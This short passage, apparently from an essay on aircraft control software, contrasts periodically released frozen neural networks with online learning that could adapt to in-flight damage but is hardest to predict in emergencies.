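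Releasing a new frozen network every few months would avoid these problems, but the aircraft couldn't adapt to damage during a flight. Online learning would be most valuable in an emergency, when engineers also have the least evidence about what the controller will learn.
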